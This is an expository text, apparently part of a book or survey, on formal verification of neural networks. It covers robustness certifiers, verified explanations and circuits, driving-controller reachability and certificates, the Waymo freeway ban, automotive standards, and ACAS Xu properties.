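If the verifier is simple enough, people can prove the verifier itself correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, did this for a method based on Lipschitz constants. Such a constant, L, limits how much the correct label's lead over another label can change per unit of change in the input. If the lead at an input is m, the decision is robust within distance ε when

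m > L·ε

for every other label. With m = 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, so the check succeeds. The program computes the constants once and can then check each new output with a little arithmetic.

Tobler and colleagues wrote the program in Dafny, a language that checks proofs about code. The errors they found in an earlier, unverified certifier show why they thought this worthwhile. For a digit classifier with specially altered weights, the earlier certifier reported that 98.42 per cent of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust, but they found counterexamples for 8,682 of them. Another bug made it certify any output in which all labels had the same score, even though the slightest change could then alter the decision.

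The verified program avoids rounding in its own calculations by using exact fractions, which makes computing the constants very slow for large networks. It still assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic, and it was this program's certificates that Murray later refuted. Murray's own certifier adds an allowance D for the rounding in the network:

m > L·ε + D.

In the example above, an allowance of 0.6 would raise the requirement to 2.1, so the certifier would not certify the input. Murray proved the underlying theory in Rocq, a proof assistant. The certifier takes milliseconds per input, and the allowance eliminates few certificates on most of the tested models, though more on CIFAR-10.

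Tobler and colleagues formally verified their code but left out the network's rounding, while Murray covers the rounding with a Python program that nobody has formally verified. Murray used language models to help write both the proofs and the program. This matters little for the proofs, because Rocq checks every step and Murray audited the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements, but the Python code has no such safeguard. Both methods rely on a single cautious estimate of the whole network's sensitivity, so they work best on networks trained to keep that estimate small. Ordinary networks still need the larger verifiers, whose code is much harder to prove correct.

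### A checklist for an unsat answer

Someone who receives an unsat as evidence can work through these steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Confirm that the network file and the property file are the ones for the product, and obtain the verifier's exact version and settings. Repeat the run.
2. Run the same property on a network known to break it. If the answer is still unsat, the property file is faulty.
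3. Search for a counterexample with a different tool and a generous time limit, using the program that will run on the device.
4. Run that version of the verifier, with the same settings, on SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU. Check that the test networks contain the types of layer that the product uses.
5. Ask for the computed bound as well as the verdict. A command proved to stay below 1.2 when the limit is 1.5 leaves ample room for rounding, but one proved to stay below 1.4999999 does not.
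6. Compare the precision, hardware and software library of the verifier with those of the device. Run the network on many inputs in both settings and record the largest difference. This is only an estimate, so the margin in step 5 should be many times larger.
7. Find out who supplied the weights. If they came from outside, ordinary test runs may not reveal the largest rounding errors, and the network needs a method that proves a limit on them.
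8. If the verifier can produce a certificate, check it with a separate program in its strictest mode. If it cannot, obtain a second unsat from a verifier that uses a different method and shares no code with the first.

If a step fails and nobody can explain why, the safety file should list the property as unknown.

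## Using a verifier to explain a decision

An unsat answer covers every allowed input, but it does not explain any single decision. An engineer can use the same verifier to explain one by running different queries. For example, the toy brake controller outputs 0 at a closing speed of 0.2 and a gap of 0.3. If hard braking means a command y above 0.5, this output is a decision not to brake hard, and the engineer may want to know which of the two inputs it depends on.

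A formal explanation is a set S of input features that, held at their present values, guarantees the decision whatever the other features do. With x₀ for the present input, the condition is

for every x ∈ X: if xᵢ = x₀ᵢ for every i ∈ S, then x and x₀ receive the same decision.

Fixing every input feature always guarantees the same decision, so people look for a minimal set, one that loses the guarantee if they drop any feature from it.

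### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard algorithm begins with all features fixed and works through them in some order. It lets the next feature vary along with those already freed, and the verifier searches for an input that changes the decision. If the answer is unsat, the feature stays free. If it is sat, the feature returns to its original value and stays there. On the toy controller this takes two queries:

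- Free the gap x₂ and hold the speed at 0.2. The command never exceeds 0.2, so the answer is unsat and the gap stays free.
- Free the speed x₁ as well. At speed 1 the command reaches 1, so the answer is sat and the speed goes back to 0.2.

The explanation is therefore x₁ = 0.2 alone. At that closing speed the controller does not brake hard at any gap. The algorithm needs only one pass through the features, because a counterexample that rules out freeing one feature remains a counterexample when the algorithm frees others later.

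Elsaleh and colleagues note that if the verifier runs out of time on a feature, that feature has to stay fixed, since freeing it might break the guarantee. The resulting set of fixed features is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

For images, most methods let a freed pixel move only by up to ε, which changes what an explanation means. With ε = 0.1, no input near (0.2, 0.3) gives the toy controller a command above 0.1, so the algorithm can free both features and the explanation is empty. With ε = 0.4, the explanation depends on which feature the algorithm frees first. If it frees the gap first, the speed has to stay fixed. If it frees the speed first, the command reaches only 0.3, so the speed stays free and the gap has to stay fixed. Both explanations are correct and minimal, but one attributes the decision to the speed and the other to the gap.

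The order can also affect the explanation's size. *FAME* gives an example with three features in which fixing the second and third is a minimal explanation, although fixing the first alone would also be enough. Finding the smallest explanation usually takes too long, because the number of candidate sets grows exponentially with the number of features.

### What heat maps leave open

The more familiar methods estimate how much each input matters without proving anything. *Don't Lie to Me!* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2023) describes how many heat maps are made by covering, blurring or masking parts of an image and recording how the output changes. Other methods use gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes, or fit a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input, as the widely used tool LIME does. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues object in *Towards Verified and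 Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that such methods highlight influential features but offer no mathematical guarantee.

The toy controller shows how gradient and masking methods can mislead. At (0.2, 0.3) both ReLUs are off, so small input changes have no effect and a gradient method gives both inputs an importance of zero. A masking method that replaces one input at a time with 0 assigns all the importance to the gap, because setting the gap to 0 raises the command from 0 to 0.2, while setting the speed to 0 leaves it unchanged. But no change in the gap alone can make the controller brake hard.

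These methods explain changes in the output rather than what keeps the decision the same. They also run quickly on networks far too large for a verifier.

### Explaining images with VeriX and FAME

*VeriX* (2022) applied the one-at-a-time algorithm to image networks and to a network for aircraft taxiing. It estimates how sensitive the network is to each feature, then tries to free the features in order, starting with the one to which the network seems least sensitive.

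An image of 1,024 pixels needs 1,024 queries this way, and with ten possible labels each query can require nine verifier runs, one per rival label. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reduces the work with a successor called VeriX+. It tries to free half of the pixels at once and divides the group only if that fails. If every pixel can be freed, two queries are enough, but if every pixel must stay fixed, VeriX+ needs more queries than the original. It also tests the most likely rival label first, and ranks pixels by computed bounds on how much changing each one within ε can affect the network's output.

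FAME avoids most of the individual queries by using each bound to free several pixels at once. CROWN bounds a rival label's lead with a linear function of the pixels, so FAME can calculate the most that each pixel could add to that lead. Suppose the rival trails by at least 10, and three pixels could add at most 2, 3 and 7. FAME can free the first two together, but not all three, because they could add 12. It frees as many pixels as the margin allows, then recomputes the bounds with a limit on how many of the remaining pixels may change at once. This limit tightens the bounds, which often lets FAME free more pixels. Because the bounds are conservative, the final set may still contain pixels that an exact verifier could free.

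The table gives average explanation sizes in pixels and average times per image. The digit images have 784 pixels and the road signs 1,024, and ε is 5 per cent for digits and 1 per cent for signs. The first two columns of results come from Wu and colleagues, and the last two from the FAME experiments, which ran on a different computer.

| Network | VeriX | VeriX+ | VeriX+ (rerun) | FAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
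| Digits, fully connected | 187 in 92 s | 180 in 28 s | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 106 in 439 s | 101 in 42 s | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 529 in 615 s | 334 in 150 s | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 569 in 1,898 s | 356 in 251 s | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks, by a factor of 25 on the last. Its explanations were smaller on three of them and larger on the fully connected sign network, although *FAME* describes the improvement in size as consistent. VeriX+ left 180 pixels fixed in one of the two sets of experiments and 280 in the other, on what appears to be the same digit network, so only comparisons within one set are safe.

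All four networks are tiny. The fully connected ones have 20 ReLUs in their hidden layers, and the sign networks distinguish only ten kinds of sign. On a larger but still small residual network for CIFAR-10 photographs, VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. FAME finished, but its main search took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. On average it freed 241 of the 1,024 pixels, so the explanation still contained about three-quarters of the picture.

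### When the verifier runs out of time

Explanations of large networks grow mainly because queries that the verifier fails to answer add pixels to them. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes a digit-reading network with about 230,000 ReLUs, for which the standard explanation of one image was "too large to be meaningful".

They therefore sort the pixels into three groups. Invariant pixels are those the verifier has proved can be freed. For a counterfactual pixel, the verifier has found an altered image that changes the decision, and for an unknown pixel it has found neither a proof nor such an image. The algorithm lets unknown pixels vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same digit image, the counterfactual pixels covered only a small area and pointed to a recognisable change from one digit into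 another.

This separates pixels known to matter from pixels that the verifier failed to settle. Their program, FaVeX, also saves time by reusing case splits from earlier queries. Elsaleh and colleagues reuse impossible combinations of ReLU states for the same purpose, but this barely shrinks the explanations. On the 70 road-sign images where their method could help, the average explanation went from 849 to 844 features. They let freed features vary over their whole range, which gives a stronger guarantee than a small ε but leaves fewer features that can be freed.

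### Finding circuits inside the network

Formal explanations identify inputs but do not explain what happens inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal parts do. One of their main tools is the circuit, a subset of those parts that reproduces the network's behaviour on some task. To test a candidate circuit, they replace the outputs of all the other parts with fixed values, often zero or an average, and compare the results with the full network's on a sample of inputs.

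Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof. They join the network and the candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ:

for every x ∈ X: ‖f_circuit(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

In the toy controller, ReLU 1 alone is such a circuit when speed and gap are both at most 0.5. ReLU 2 is always off in this region, so replacing its output with 0 doesn't change the network's output, and δ can be 0. The guarantee doesn't hold outside the region. At (1, 1), for example, the circuit outputs 0 and the full network outputs 1.

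The search starts from the whole network and removes one part at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds. Hadad and colleagues ran it on four sets of images, including runway pictures for a taxiing aircraft, and compared it with a version that used samples instead of proofs. The parts were neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others.

| Images | Parts kept, sampling | Sampled circuits that held | Parts kept, verifier | Time, verifier |
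|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Road signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Runway | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

Sampling took less than half a second on average, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the small regions around the test images. All of the verifier's circuits held by construction, because the search never removes a part without a proof. More informatively, the proven circuits needed at most about three more parts on average than the sampled ones.

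A second guarantee covers the values that replace the removed parts. A part may never produce zero in normal use, so a circuit that works with zeros may fail with realistic values. Hadad and colleagues can require the circuit to stay within δ for every value that the removed parts could take over a region of inputs. Circuits found using zeros or averages met this requirement in only 33 to 63 per cent of cases.

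Minimality is harder to guarantee for circuits than for input features, because adding a part can break a circuit, while fixing another input never breaks a formal explanation. If two neurons cancel each other out, removing either one changes the output but removing both does not, so a search that removes one part at a time keeps both. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit has to satisfy both guarantees and the replacement values cover a wide enough range. Even then, a proven circuit is a list of neurons or filters, and people still have to work out what each one does.

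### Whether the answer helps anyone

An explanation can be correct and minimal without showing whether the decision was right. At speed 0.8 and gap 0.9, the toy controller brakes at 0.7, harder than it would at a gap of 0.5. A monotonicity check exposes this defect. The formal explanation is only that the speed is 0.8, because at that speed the controller brakes at 0.6 or more for every gap. A driver given this explanation would not learn about the defect.

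For images, the order in which the method checks pixels can determine whether an explanation looks sensible. Wu and colleagues show a 30 mph sign for which VeriX fixed 276 pixels, many of them scattered over the background, while VeriX+ fixed 117, mostly around the number. They prefer the second explanation because it makes more sense. Both sets of pixels guarantee the same decision by the same network, so the tidier one is not evidence that the network recognizes signs as people do. Doctors who read their own meaning into a heat map could do the same with a proven set of pixels. Wu and colleagues leave for future work whether people find the explanations useful, and the FAME experiments measure only explanation size and computation time.

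Formal explanations look more useful for networks with a few physical inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five, so the basic algorithm needs only five queries per advisory. If the explanation of a "turn right" advisory left out the distance to the other aircraft, the network would give the same advisory at any distance in the allowed range. An engineer would want to know why, but a pilot with seconds to react could do little with that information.

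The size of an explanation alone can also warn that an answer may be wrong or that the input is not the kind of image the network was trained on. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the fully connected digit network needed 177 fixed pixels on average when it was right and 399 when it was wrong. When they gave the convolutional digit network other kinds of images, a random CIFAR-10 photograph had a larger explanation than a random digit 93 per cent of the time, and a random road sign did 98 per cent of the time. Combining explanation size with the network's confidence identified right and wrong answers with 82 per cent accuracy for digits and 73 per cent for road signs. The check takes half a minute or more per image, so it is better suited to reviewing stored cases than to use in a moving car.

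## Verifying networks for cars, alone and in the control loop

A self-driving car has to recognise what is around it and then choose how to steer and brake. Researchers mostly verify these two tasks separately. For recognition, they try to prove that small changes to a picture don't change the network's answer. For control, they combine a network with equations of motion and try to prove that the car stays out of danger, either for a few seconds or indefinitely.

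### Road signs

*Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) sets verification problems for classifying road signs, the step after a car has found a sign in the camera picture. The road-sign benchmark in VNN-COMP is based on these problems and has three small networks and 43 classes of German sign. The networks are binarised, meaning nearly all their weights are −1 or 1. This cuts the storage for the largest one from 6,932 to 226 kilobytes.

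| Input in pixels | Parameters | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1.78 million | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 48 × 48 | 0.91 million | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |
| 30 × 30 | 1.01 million | 81.54% | not given | not given |

The percentages give accuracy after training only on German signs. The Belgian and Chinese tests included only sign types also found in the German collection, yet the largest network still misread almost one in five Chinese signs. A robustness proof around German photographs would not have revealed this weakness.

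The property being verified is local robustness when each colour value may change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps. Each of the three networks has three photographs, and each photograph is checked at all five limits, which gives 45 problems. The time limit is eight minutes per problem.

No verifier proved any of the 45 properties in the 2023 competition, and none did in 2026. In 2023, four of the seven tools found counterexamples, but those four also received nine penalties in total for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded no penalties on these problems, and α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and left nine problems undecided. Each photograph appears in only five problems, so the 36 counterexamples show that changes of up to 15, or 6 per cent of the scale, can make the networks misread at least eight of the nine photographs. Nine photographs are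 too few to estimate a failure rate, but the results do not support a carmaker's calling these networks robust.

Binarised networks are also hard to verify. Their non-linear step jumps from −1 to 1 when its input crosses zero. If a verifier cannot determine the input's sign, it must allow for both outputs, however narrow the input's range. With a ReLU, a narrower range reduces the error. The step also makes counterexamples harder to find because it is flat everywhere except at zero, so small changes to the pixels don't show which direction to search.

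### Object detectors

Proofs have been more successful for a benchmark that uses a small object detector based on YOLOv2, a network that finds and labels objects in a single pass. The benchmark replaces the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and reduces the input to 52 by 52 pixels. The detector divides the picture into a grid of 13 by 13 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, 845 in all. The property requires that at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence after any allowed change to the pixels.

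In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved 64 each, and PyRAT proved 50. No tool found a counterexample. The designers had trained the detector against attacks, which probably helped. The property is also fairly weak, because it does not forbid extra boxes. A detector could satisfy it and still report a pedestrian on an empty road, which might make the car brake unnecessarily.

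Results were worse for another detector benchmark, based on pictures of Chinese road signs. Four tools each found that 11 of its 39 properties were true and 28 were false.

Tumlin and colleagues also checked three properties of the small YOLO detector by sampling, with 9,230 samples and about two minutes for each property. With at least 99.9 per cent confidence, the samples yield a set that contains the output for a new random input with at least 99.9 per cent probability. One input in a thousand may therefore produce an output outside the set. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes a thousand in 33 seconds, and those pictures may not resemble the random samples. Sound proofs are usually available for this detector and are much more informative.

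Detectors in production cars are far larger. The system Tesla described at its AI Day in 2021 used eight cameras, each producing images of 1,280 by 960 pixels, about 450 times as many pixels as the small detector's input. Carmakers rarely publish their networks' parameter counts, but the original YOLOv2 has about 50 million. The results for the reduced version therefore do not suggest that current verifiers could handle a production detector.

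### Why one correct output is not enough

Even with perfect recognition, a proof about single braking commands may not prevent a crash. Suppose an engineer proves that a network always brakes fully when the gap to an obstacle is less than 10 metres. The car is approaching the obstacle at 10 metres per second and can slow down by 4 metres per second every second. It needs

10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 metres

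to stop. If the network first brakes at 10 metres, the car hits the obstacle although every command obeyed the rule. The opposite can also happen. A poor command may do no harm if the network corrects it a tenth of a second later.

Whether a command is safe therefore depends on how the car moves and on the commands that follow. Engineers call the network and the car together a closed loop, because each command changes the speed and the gap, which become the network's next inputs. Closed-loop reachability computes a set that contains every state the car could get into:

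1. Start with a set of states, such as a range of gaps and a range of speeds.
2. Bound the network's command for every state in the set.
3. Use the equations of motion to bound where the car can be until the next command.
4. Check that this set contains no unsafe state, then repeat from step 2 with the states possible at the time of the next command.

### Five seconds of adaptive cruise control

The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools for neural control systems on 12 benchmarks. One benchmark is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a chosen speed but slows it down behind slower traffic. ARCH-COMP is an annual "friendly competition" without a ranking. This category tests networks in closed loops, whereas VNN-COMP mostly tests them in isolation.

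In the benchmark, the car in front travels at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, about 115 kilometres per hour. The following car travels at 30 to 30.2 metres per second and is 79 to 100 metres behind. The front car then brakes, with a commanded acceleration of −2 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, the gap must never fall below

10 + 1.4v metres,

where v is the speed of the following car. At 30 metres per second, this is 52 metres.

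A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the following car. Its inputs are the chosen speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the difference in speed. Every 0.1 seconds it issues a commanded acceleration c. The real acceleration a follows with a delay and is slightly reduced by air drag:

rate of change of a = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v².

All four tools proved the property, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. However, under these equations, a controller that always commanded zero acceleration would also pass. From the worst starting state, the gap would still be about 67 metres after five seconds. It would fall below the safe distance before the seventh second, and the cars would collide after about ten seconds. The five-second proof therefore does not establish that the network brakes when it needs to. Testing that would require a longer time period or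 a smaller starting gap.

### How errors accumulate

Verifying a controller over a longer time is difficult because each round of the calculation starts from the previous round's bounds. Suppose a car's speed differs from its target by at most 1 metre per second, and the controller halves the difference at each step. After ten steps, the true difference is at most 0.001 metres per second.

A tool that uses plain intervals places the difference between −1 and 1 metres per second and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5. If it does not record that the correction always opposes the difference, it adds the two ranges and gets −1.5 to 1.5. The range grows by half at every step. After ten steps, the tool allows a difference of up to 57.7 metres per second, or more than 200 kilometres per hour, although the car has almost reached its target speed.

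Better tools keep a formula that links the command to the state. If the formula gives the correction as minus half the difference, give or take 0.01, the new difference is half the old one, with the same margin. The range then shrinks and settles at ±0.02. CROWN-Reach, an extension of α,β-CROWN to control systems, gets such formulas from linear bounds on the network. It combines them with Taylor models, which describe the motion with a polynomial plus a margin of error.

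These margins enter the calculation again at every step, and some systems amplify them. In a spacecraft-docking benchmark, simulated runs looked stable, but the set computed by the tool CORA "explodes over time". JuliaReach, another of the four tools, could prove the docking property only with the range of starting speeds halved. Sasaki and colleagues also blame the safety rule, because its speed limit is a non-linear function of the distance to the other spacecraft.

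Tools can also divide the starting states into smaller sets, just as a verifier splits a network's input region. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 boxes and almost an hour to verify a drone controller over five seconds. CORA verified the same controller in 33 seconds, so the choice of method can matter more than computing power.

### The ARCH-COMP results of 2026

The table gives results for six of the 23 tasks in the 12 benchmarks. A time means the tool proved the property, and a dash means the report lists no result.

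| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Simple car model reaching a target | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | – | 7.1 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | – | not proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Drone reaching a set height | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | unknown |
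| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |

The two controllers for the obstacle task are the same size, with two layers of 64 neurons each. The designers trained the robust one on whole sets of states instead of single states, which cut CORA's proof time from almost seven minutes to about two seconds. An engineer who expects to verify a closed loop should therefore plan for verification before training the controller.

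immrax analyses a slightly different system from the other tools. It assumes that the network adjusts its command continuously, while the benchmarks hold each command until the next one. For a pendulum controller, the other three tools proved the property and immrax found a violation. Both answers can be correct, because the timing of the commands is part of what the tools prove. A carmaker has to model the delays of the real computer and brakes for the same reason.

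The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the verdicts hardly changed, although JuliaReach became considerably faster. No controller has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The controllers receive exact positions and speeds, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors. The tools can still find faults that checking single outputs would miss, including encounters in which an aircraft advisory network fails to keep two aircraft apart.

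### Barrier certificates

Reachability covers a limited time, but a motorway journey may last hours. A barrier certificate can prove safety for all time by dealing with a single step. It is a function B that assigns a number to each state x and meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for the next state x′.

The car starts with B at or below zero, and no step can raise B above zero, so the car never reaches an unsafe state. Errors do not accumulate because the proof covers only one step at a time.

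For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a natural choice compares the stopping distance with the gap. If v is the speed, d is the gap and full braking takes off 5 metres per second every second, then

B = v²/10 − d.

At 30 metres per second, B is zero when the gap is 90 metres, exactly the distance needed to stop. Suppose for simplicity that the brakes act at once and the network adjusts its command continuously. Under full braking, the stopping distance v²/10 and the gap both shrink by v metres per second, so B stays the same. The car therefore stays safe if the network commands full braking at every state where B is zero. This is an ordinary input-output property, which a verifier can check without simulating the journey.

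A real car needs a margin because its brakes take time to respond and, at 30 metres per second, it travels 3 metres between commands issued 0.1 seconds apart. The engineer must also make assumptions about other drivers. A less cautious certificate may rely on the assumption that a moving car ahead cannot stop faster than its brakes allow, which is false if that car hits a lorry and stops almost instantly.

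People can write B by hand for a simple system, but for more complicated ones they often train a second network as the certificate. The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP joins such a network to the controller and the equations of motion so that an ordinary verifier can check them together. It covers control tasks with two to six state variables and requires the conditions to hold throughout a bounded region. In 2026, the leading tools proved six of the 12 instances and refuted the other six. The benchmark includes a first version and a fine-tuned version of each certificate, so the refuted instances may mostly be the first versions.

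### Lyapunov certificates

A barrier certificate shows that a system avoids danger, but not that it gets where it should. A car that never moved would satisfy many safety conditions. To prove stability, which here means that the system settles at a target state, engineers use a Lyapunov function V. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step:

V(x′) < V(x) for every x except the target.

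For the speed controller that halves its error e at each step, V = e² works because its next value, e²/4, is smaller unless e is already zero. This settles the question for all future steps, while plain intervals could not settle it for ten.

The condition usually holds only near the target, so engineers look for a region V < c in which it holds everywhere. A system that starts in this region cannot leave it, because V would have to rise. LSNC-ReLU, the drone-stability benchmark in VNN-COMP, checks randomly chosen rings within such a region, given by

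c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found that 68 of the 80 rings satisfied the property and 12 did not. Proofs for separate rings establish stability only if the rings together cover the whole region that matters. In this benchmark, the drone's motion also comes from a small ReLU network trained to approximate the physical equations. The proofs therefore apply to the approximate drone, and someone would have to bound the difference before applying them to the original equations, let alone to a real drone.

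For driving, Lyapunov certificates are best suited to tasks with a clear target state, such as holding a speed or staying in the middle of a lane. They are less suited to crossing a busy junction, which has no single target state.

### What Waymo's record covers

Companies that run driverless cars rely mainly on their record on the road, rather than formal verification, as evidence of safety. Waymo has published analyses of more than 100 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

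This evidence covers what a proof about a small controller cannot, such as real sensors, weather, software faults and other people's mistakes. But deaths are much rarer than injuries. Even 100 million miles without a death would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fatal crashes happen less than once in 33 million miles. Drivers in the United States already do better than that on average.

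On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both regular service and driverless testing. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* says it will remain until the company corrects the problems. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states.

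The ban is consistent with Waymo's findings. A count of injury crashes does not include a car that enters a construction zone without hurting anyone. An average over many millions of miles can also look excellent even if the cars handle one uncommon situation badly.

A proof could have covered part of this situation. If the car's software has marked a lane as closed, an engineer can try to prove that the planner never chooses a path into it. A closed-loop proof could also show that the car stops in time. At 65 miles per hour, or about 29 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared takes about 84 metres. Half a second of delay adds another 15 metres, so the car has to detect the closure from roughly 100 metres away.

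No current verifier could have proved that the car would recognise every closure from that distance, because nobody can describe in pixel values every way that cones, signs and parked lorries may close a road. The police traffic break is harder, since the lanes are physically open and the car has to understand what the officers want. Someone also has to think of a situation before they can write a property for it. If the fault lay in the planner, a proof attempt might have exposed it. If it lay in recognition, or if nobody had written a requirement for traffic breaks, a proof about the planner could have succeeded without changing how the cars behaved.

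### What the automotive standards ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of failure. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning dangers that arise although no part has broken, for instance because a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for a situation. Developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then have to show that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazards is acceptable. A proof can help with a known hazard if an engineer can write it as a property. For unknown hazards, developers depend on driving, simulation and reports from cars already in use.

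ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both this approach and that of ISO 26262, the older standard for faults in a car's electronics, to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, control the quality of the training and test data, and support their safety claims with a structured argument. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 requires a mathematical proof about a network. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software units at its two highest levels of risk, but it was written for conventional code. ISO/IEC 24029-2, which comes from outside the car industry, gives more specific guidance on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.

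The freeway calculation suggests one place where a proof is worth a carmaker's effort. A closed-loop proof for the planner and brakes can establish that the car stops safely if it recognises a closure from at least 100 metres away. That distance gives the recognition team a measurable target, and testers can find out how often the car meets it at night, in rain and with unfamiliar arrangements of cones.

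## Verifying networks for aircraft

All large airliners carry TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots how to avoid a collision. Its planned successor, ACAS X, includes a version for unmanned aircraft called ACAS Xu. The networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu are the best-known test case in neural network verification, and verifiers can now check their standard properties within seconds. These properties concern single advisories, however, and researchers who analyzed whole encounters between two aircraft found that the aircraft could still collide.

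### From a lookup table to 45 networks

An optimisation program produced the ACAS Xu lookup table by modelling encounters as a decision problem with uncertain outcomes and balancing the risk of collision against needless alerts. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft computers, whereas the networks that reproduce it need less than 3 megabytes. The networks also give continuous outputs between the table's entries, so they can sometimes outperform it.

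Seven quantities describe an encounter. The time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine possible values) and the previous advisory (five possible values) determine which of 45 networks is used. The other five quantities are the network's inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to one's own, and the two speeds.

Each network scores five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is needed. A weak left or right turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLUs, with 13,305 weights and biases in total. At four bytes per weight or bias, the 45 networks together take up about 2.4 megabytes.

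Earlier work to certify the system relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks, so they used their verifier, Reluplex, to check ten properties.

### Ten properties, then and now

Property 1 concerns a distant and much slower intruder. If the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (17 kilometres) away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while one's own aircraft flies at at least 1,145 feet per second, the score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500. The property limits this score but does not guarantee that it is the lowest.

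Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching almost head-on. The property applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and the two aircraft's headings differ by at least 3.10 radians (178 degrees). The aircraft using the network must be flying at 980 feet per second or faster, and the intruder at 960 or faster.

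The table compares Reluplex's results with those from the 2026 competition, where the leading tools settled all 186 queries. The times are totals for the queries Reluplex finished.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Time, 2017 | Result, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 proved, 4 undecided | 110 hours | 45 proved |
| 2 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours | 6 proved, 39 refuted |
| 3 | 42 proved | 8 hours | 42 proved, 3 refuted |
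| 4 | 42 proved | 3 hours | 42 proved, 3 refuted |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | 4 proved | 89 hours | 4 proved |
| 7 | undecided | – | refuted |
| 8 | refuted | 11 hours | refuted |

Reluplex took about ten days of computing time in total. In the run times that Ladner and colleagues list, PyRAT proved property 1 for all 45 networks in just over a minute. Property 6 took Reluplex 50 hours and Vibecheck 8.4 seconds. Newer hardware explains part of the speedup, but the methods have also improved greatly.

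Property 7 states that a particular network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Such a turn would be unnecessary but not obviously dangerous. Reluplex could not prove or disprove the property, but α,β-CROWN now finds a counterexample in 0.37 seconds.

Several other refutations do not reveal faults. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder. When Reluplex refuted it for 35 networks, Katz and colleagues learned that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory. For properties 3 and 4, the original definitions excluded three networks that apply when the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a long time. Later researchers checked all 45 networks, and all the refutations came from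 those three.

The old and new results also seem to disagree about one network. Of the 36 networks that Reluplex checked for property 2, current tools prove the property for two, but Reluplex proved it for only one. One possible explanation is a rounding error, because Reluplex calculated with rounded numbers and Katz and colleagues said they could not guarantee soundness. Another is a small difference between the two property files.

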